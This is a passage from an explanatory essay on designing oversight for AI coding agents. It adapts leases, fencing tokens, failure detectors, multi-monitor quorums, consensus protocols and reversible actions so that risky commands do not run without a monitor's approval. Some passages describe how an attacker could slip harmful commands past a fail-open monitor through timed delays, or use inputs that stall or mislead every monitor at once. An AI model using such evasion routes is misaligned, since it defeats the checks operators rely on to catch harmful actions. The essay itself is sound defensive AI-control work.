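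An attacker who knows about the comparison could also delay harmless commands, but this is hard to hide. To keep the share of "block" verdicts at 1% while delaying 10 harmful commands, they would have to delay about 990 harmless ones. There would then be about four times as many timeouts as usual over the 100 days.

These comparisons can expose a long campaign but would miss an attacker who needs to get only one command through. A single extra "block" among 338 late verdicts looks like chance, and a fail-open system has already run the command by the time that verdict arrives.

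## Can a system be built so that it need not guess?

A system does not have to guess whether a silent monitor is slow or dead if every risky command needs a permission whose validity the system can check directly. Checking a permission is much easier than finding out what has happened to the monitor. Engineers have built systems this way for decades, mostly for file servers, locks and payments. An operator can adapt their designs to AI monitors, although all of the designs sometimes stop safe work.

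### Permissions that expire

A lease gives its holder certain rights for a limited time. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed this arrangement for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. While a computer holds a lease on a file, the server may not change the file without that computer's approval. If the computer doesn't answer, the server waits until the lease runs out and then makes the change, so it doesn't have to determine whether the computer has crashed.

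For an AI agent, the lease would cover the right to run commands. The monitor grants 60 seconds at a time and renews the lease only after reviewing the agent's latest actions. The agent stops if the renewals stop, whether the monitor is slow, dead or cut off by an attacker. This is especially useful with a monitor that reports only suspicious activity, because its failure is otherwise hard to notice.

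Other people may rely on the lease having ended. For example, an engineer might wait for it to expire by the monitor's clock before repairing a database that the agent was using. Gray and Cheriton point out that it is dangerous if the grantor's clock runs fast or the holder's runs slow. The opposite errors only cause extra renewals.

Suppose each clock is wrong by at most 1%. The system starts counting when it sends a lease request for the agent, and the monitor starts counting when it grants the lease. If the monitor's clock is 1% fast, its 60-second count lasts only 59.4 real seconds. In that time, a system clock that is 1% slow advances by 58.8 seconds, so the system must stop the agent when its own count reaches 58.8.

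The system starts counting before the monitor does, so its count ends first, however long the messages take. If the reply arrives after 2 seconds, the agent has 56.8 seconds left, and if it arrives after a minute, the agent has none. This example allows 2% of the lease for clock error. *The Redlock Algorithm*, a guide to a locking method for the Redis database, gives 1–2% as typical.

A lease requires only a known limit on clock drift, which is much easier to get than the known limit on message delay that a perfect timeout would require.

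The length of the lease determines how long the agent can work after the monitor fails. In Gray and Cheriton's file system, a 10-second lease removed 90% of the messages needed to check with the server at every access, and longer leases saved little more. An agent that proposes 1,000 risky commands a day averages one every 86 seconds, so a 60-second lease usually covers one at most. A malfunctioning agent could run hundreds in that time, so each irreversible command should still need its own verdict.

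A task can continue after a lease runs out. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes a Google service whose leases last 12 seconds by default. When a program's lease runs out, the program pauses for up to 45 seconds while it tries to restore contact, and if it succeeds, it carries on without restarting. An agent could pause in the same way.

### Actions that outlast their permission

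Suppose the system lets the agent start a ten-minute change to a database when its count is at 58 seconds. The lease expires 0.8 seconds later, and the change continues for almost ten minutes without a valid lease. Stopping it then might leave the database half changed. The system would be safer if it first compared the longest time an action could take with the time left on the lease. If the action might outlast the lease, the system can request a longer one or split the action into steps that each need a valid lease.

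Even a short action can run late. Kleppmann (2016) explains in *How to do distributed locking* that a program can check its lease, pause for several minutes while it frees memory, and then act as though the lease were still valid. Checking again just before the action doesn't solve this, because the pause can come between the check and the action. Network delays can cause the same problem. In an incident at GitHub, the network held some messages for about 90 seconds. With that delay, a command sent at the start of a 60-second lease would arrive about 30 seconds after the lease expired.

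### Numbered permissions

Fencing closes this gap by having the resource, such as a storage server, check each command when it arrives. Every new permission gets a higher number than the last, and the resource rejects any command whose number is lower than the highest it has received. In Kleppmann's example, a program with permission 33 pauses so long that another program gets permission 34 and writes to a file. When the first program resumes and tries to write, the storage server rejects its request.

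A stale approval from a monitor could fail in the same way:

1. The first monitor approves the deletion of a directory and stamps the command with number 33. The network delays the command on its way to the storage server.
2. The system hears nothing more, suspects a crash and appoints a spare monitor with number 34. The spare registers its number with the storage server before it judges anything.
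3. The agent submits the deletion again. The spare finds that the directory now holds the only copy of a customer's data, and it blocks the command.
4. The first command finally arrives with number 33. The server has already seen 34 and rejects it.

The registration in step 2 is essential. In Kleppmann's example, the server receives number 34 with the second program's write. A monitor that blocks a command sends no write, so without registration the server would never have received 34 and would have carried out the deletion.

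The first monitor may still be alive, but its approvals no longer count, so the false suspicion does no harm. The numbers don't help if the files change while the same monitor is in charge, so the approval can also include the version of the files that the monitor examined. Chubby gives each file a number that rises whenever its contents change, and a program can ask for its change to go through only if that number is still current.

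Fencing works only if the resource checks the numbers. Burrows reports that this takes little work on a file server, which needs only one extra number in each write request and one test on arrival. For servers that can't do it, Chubby keeps a lock unavailable for up to a minute after its holder disappears. Burrows calls this protection imperfect, and a command that arrived 90 seconds late, as one did at GitHub, could get past it.

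Many of the things a coding agent uses, such as ordinary shell programs and other companies' websites, don't check permission numbers. An operator can send commands through a gateway that does, but a command delayed after that check is unprotected. Where a resource can check the numbers itself, which is called fencing, even people who disagree about relying on clocks tend to accept the value of doing so. Kleppmann argues that Redlock, the Redis locking method, is unsafe because it depends on timing, while the creator of Redis defends it as safe in practice. According to *The Redlock Algorithm*, both agree that fencing gives stronger guarantees.

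### Stopping the suspect first

Another approach is to make the suspicion true, as Isis did by expelling suspects. The system stops the suspected monitor, confirms that it has stopped, and only then starts a replacement.

*Detecting failures in distributed systems with the FALCON spy network* (Leners, Wu and colleagues, 2011) describes a faster version, called Falcon. It places small checking programs called spies at several levels of a machine: the application, the operating system, the software that runs virtual machines, and the network switch. Each spy uses information from inside its own level. For example, a spy for a web server can check whether the main loop is still handling requests.

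When an application appears to have crashed, a spy checks the operating system's list for its process. If the process is missing, Falcon reports it as down. If it is there, the spy kills it and checks the list every 5 milliseconds until it disappears. If the operating system itself seems stuck, Falcon stops the virtual machine, and if the whole computer seems dead, Falcon shuts off the computer's network port. Falcon tries to stop only the smallest part needed to be sure of the failure. A five-minute timeout covers failures that the spies miss.

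Falcon's median detection time ranged from 75.5 to 369 milliseconds across seven kinds of failure. An application crash was slowest to detect, mainly because the Java software running the application took several hundred milliseconds to shut down. Detectors that relied on messages every 5 seconds took seconds to notice the same failures. For a fair comparison, Leners and colleagues measured a version of Falcon that doesn't kill anything, so these times exclude any killing and confirming.

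They also tested whether Falcon would kill healthy processes under seven kinds of heavy load or delay. It left them alone in five. When virtual machines competed for memory, it wrongly killed one of them, and when one machine flooded another with messages, it cut off a healthy machine in 4 of 15 runs. As with Isis, these mistakes never make Falcon's reports false, but they destroy useful work.

A spy for an AI monitor could check whether the model is still producing tokens. It would have to run on the same machine as the model, which is impossible for most customers of a model provider. These customers also can't stop the provider's process, but they can refuse its approvals by moving to a higher permission number.

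The stop command can itself be late. If the network between Falcon and the suspect fails, Falcon reports nothing until the connection returns, because the suspect might still be working. An operator who started a replacement during that time could have two active monitors. Leners and colleagues suggest a switch that disconnects the machine when it stops receiving regular messages. Like a lease, this works without a stop command having to arrive. Even after a confirmed stop, an approval the old monitor sent earlier may still be in transit, so the resource still needs fencing.

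### Requiring several approvals

With several monitors, the system can run a command as soon as enough of them approve, without working out why the others are silent. Suppose there are m monitors. At most f of them fail to approve a safe command, and at most b approve a harmful one. The number of approvals required, k, must satisfy

b < k ≤ m − f.

The first half blocks harmful commands, because b mistaken monitors can't supply k approvals. The second half lets safe commands through, because m − f monitors remain to approve them. With m = 5, f = 2 and b = 2, k must be 3.

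Aspnes describes a similar rule for storage servers that may lie. If b + 1 servers must report the same answer, b liars cannot fake one. The system must also be able to work without the liars, since they could otherwise halt it by refusing to take part. For monitors, f must therefore count those that wrongly withhold approval as well as those that crash. If two of the five monitors crash and two others wrongly block a safe command, only one approval arrives and the command never runs. Tolerating that case requires setting f to 4 and using seven monitors.

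If the monitors fail independently, the gains are large. In the log-normal example, one live verdict in 300 takes longer than 30 seconds. The third-fastest of five verdicts would be that late only about once in 2.6 million commands. If each monitor is down 0.5% of the time, three of the five would be down together for only about 10 seconds in 90 days.

These gains disappear if one input slows all five monitors. If all five are of the same kind and read the long conversation from the earlier example, no approval arrives for 72 seconds. If an attacker's text keeps all five busy indefinitely, five monitors are silent when the operator had allowed for two. The three approvals never arrive, so the command stays on hold and the agent stays stopped.

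An input that misleads all five monitors is worse, because the harmful command gets five approvals and runs. Claude Code's classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions in Anthropic's small sample. If five monitors each missed that share independently, at least three would miss the same action about 3.7% of the time. If they all missed the same actions, the figure would be 17%. Monitors built on different models, hosted by different providers and given different parts of the conversation should share fewer failures, but an operator would have to test them on the same difficult cases to find out.

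### Agreement without a clock

One machine can count approvals without the monitors having to agree with each other, but everything then depends on that machine. If several machines keep the record of approved commands, they have to agree on its contents, so the impossibility theorem of Fischer and colleagues applies again.

Miller, Xia and colleagues (2016), in *The Honey Badger of BFT Protocols*, get around this with randomness. Their protocol, HoneyBadgerBFT, keeps a shared list on N machines, of which up to f may fail or behave maliciously, as long as N is at least 3f + 1. Four machines can therefore tolerate one faulty machine, and seven can tolerate two. With four machines, each round works roughly as follows:

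1. Each machine picks a random batch of waiting commands, encrypts it and sends it to the others. Decrypting it takes at least two machines, so an attacker who controls one can't see which batch holds a particular command and keep that batch out.
2. The machines vote on whether to include each batch. A machine votes for every batch that reaches it. Once the group has accepted three batches, the machine votes against any on which it hasn't yet voted.
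3. When all the votes are settled, the machines decrypt the accepted batches together and add the commands to the list in a fixed order.

At each step, a machine waits until it has received enough messages, however long that takes. The voting uses shared random coin flips, and the chance that a vote is still undecided shrinks towards zero as voting continues. The theorem does not apply because it covers only deterministic protocols.

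Miller and colleagues compared HoneyBadgerBFT with PBFT, which uses a timer to decide when to replace its leader. They simulated a network in which one machine had crashed. The network delayed messages whenever a working machine was due to lead and delivered them quickly when it was the crashed machine's turn. PBFT kept trying to change leaders and made no progress. HoneyBadgerBFT has no leader to wait for, so it could have used the periods of fast delivery. They also ran it over Tor, which hides users' locations by passing messages through several relays. Messages took 12 seconds on average and one took 316, but they did not have to adjust any settings.

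HoneyBadgerBFT cannot guarantee that it will finish by a particular time, so a command that must stop a faulty release within 20 seconds may be agreed on too late. The protocol makes progress only if the network eventually delivers every message between working machines, and its proof assumes that each machine has unlimited room to store messages in the meantime. Like any consensus protocol, it also does not keep harmful commands off the list.

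### Limiting the monitor's work

The opposite approach is to make the monitor's delay so predictable that a timeout becomes reliable. An operator can start by limiting how much computation each verdict may use. Falcon does something similar by giving an application 100 milliseconds of processor time to respond. Time the application spends waiting for a busy processor doesn't count, so a crowded machine doesn't make it look dead.

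For an AI monitor, the equivalent is a limit on the tokens it may read and write. If the monitor reaches the limit before deciding, the surrounding software can report that. The command still has no verdict, but the reason is clear and nothing needs to be restarted.

The monitor also needs computing capacity that no other program can use up. Falcon gives some of its checking programs the highest priority on the machine. In one test, Leners and colleagues ran a program that kept starting more programs until it overwhelmed the virtual machine. For half an hour, Falcon checked every tenth of a second whether its high-priority process had run. The process needed to run only once per interval, and it always ran at least 34 times.

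Together, these measures can nearly provide the known limit on delay that a perfect timeout needs. In the earlier example, reading the long conversation takes 24 seconds, and a maximum of 2,000 output tokens limits the writing to 60 seconds. If the monitor has a server to itself and messages take at most a second each way, a live monitor will answer or report that it has reached its token limit within 86 seconds, so a longer silence means that something is broken.

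This is expensive because a server reserved for one agent's monitor would be idle about 96% of the time, assuming 1,000 checks a day at an average of 3.3 seconds each. Leners and colleagues consider systems that guarantee such limits everywhere too expensive for large data centres. Guaranteeing a limit for a single monitor is a much smaller job, but failing hardware could still make the monitor miss it. A strict limit on tokens also blocks some legitimate commands after long conversations.

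### Actions that can be taken back

The system can sometimes let the agent continue without a verdict by making the action provisional. In the earlier deletion example, the system could have moved the directory to a holding area instead of deleting it, and moved it back when the late "block" verdict arrived. Similarly, some financial systems delay completing payments so that someone can still reverse them, according to Miller and colleagues.

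The final deletion must still require an "allow" verdict. If the holding area empties automatically after seven days, a deletion will go through when the monitor is down for a week, and the system has only replaced a 30-second fail-open timeout with a seven-day one. The agent must also be unable to empty the holding area on its own.

Provisional actions use storage and can disrupt other work. A program that needs the directory will fail while the directory is in the holding area, even though the data is intact. Some actions can't be provisional once they take effect. An email can wait in an outbox, but nobody can reliably recall it after it leaves the company.

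### Why some safe work must still stop

If their assumptions hold, these designs can all prevent a command from taking permanent effect just because its verdict is late or missing, but none can also guarantee that every safe command runs on time. When a command's deadline arrives without an approval, the system can't tell whether the monitor has crashed or will approve the command a second later. If the system never runs a command without approval, it must miss the deadline in both cases.

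Extra monitors and reserved servers make this situation rarer, but an attacker who can delay every approval for an hour can still stop the agent's risky work for that hour. That work includes the few commands that prevent damage, such as the one to stop a faulty release.

The operator can get those commands approved in advance, like the robot's emergency actions in *AuthGuard-R*. While the monitor is working, it can examine the exact command for stopping a particular release and issue an approval that lasts until the release is complete. The system can then run that command immediately, even if the monitor has since crashed. But the monitor has to judge the command before anyone knows the circumstances in which the agent will use it, so advance approval is best kept for commands that do little harm if run at the wrong moment.
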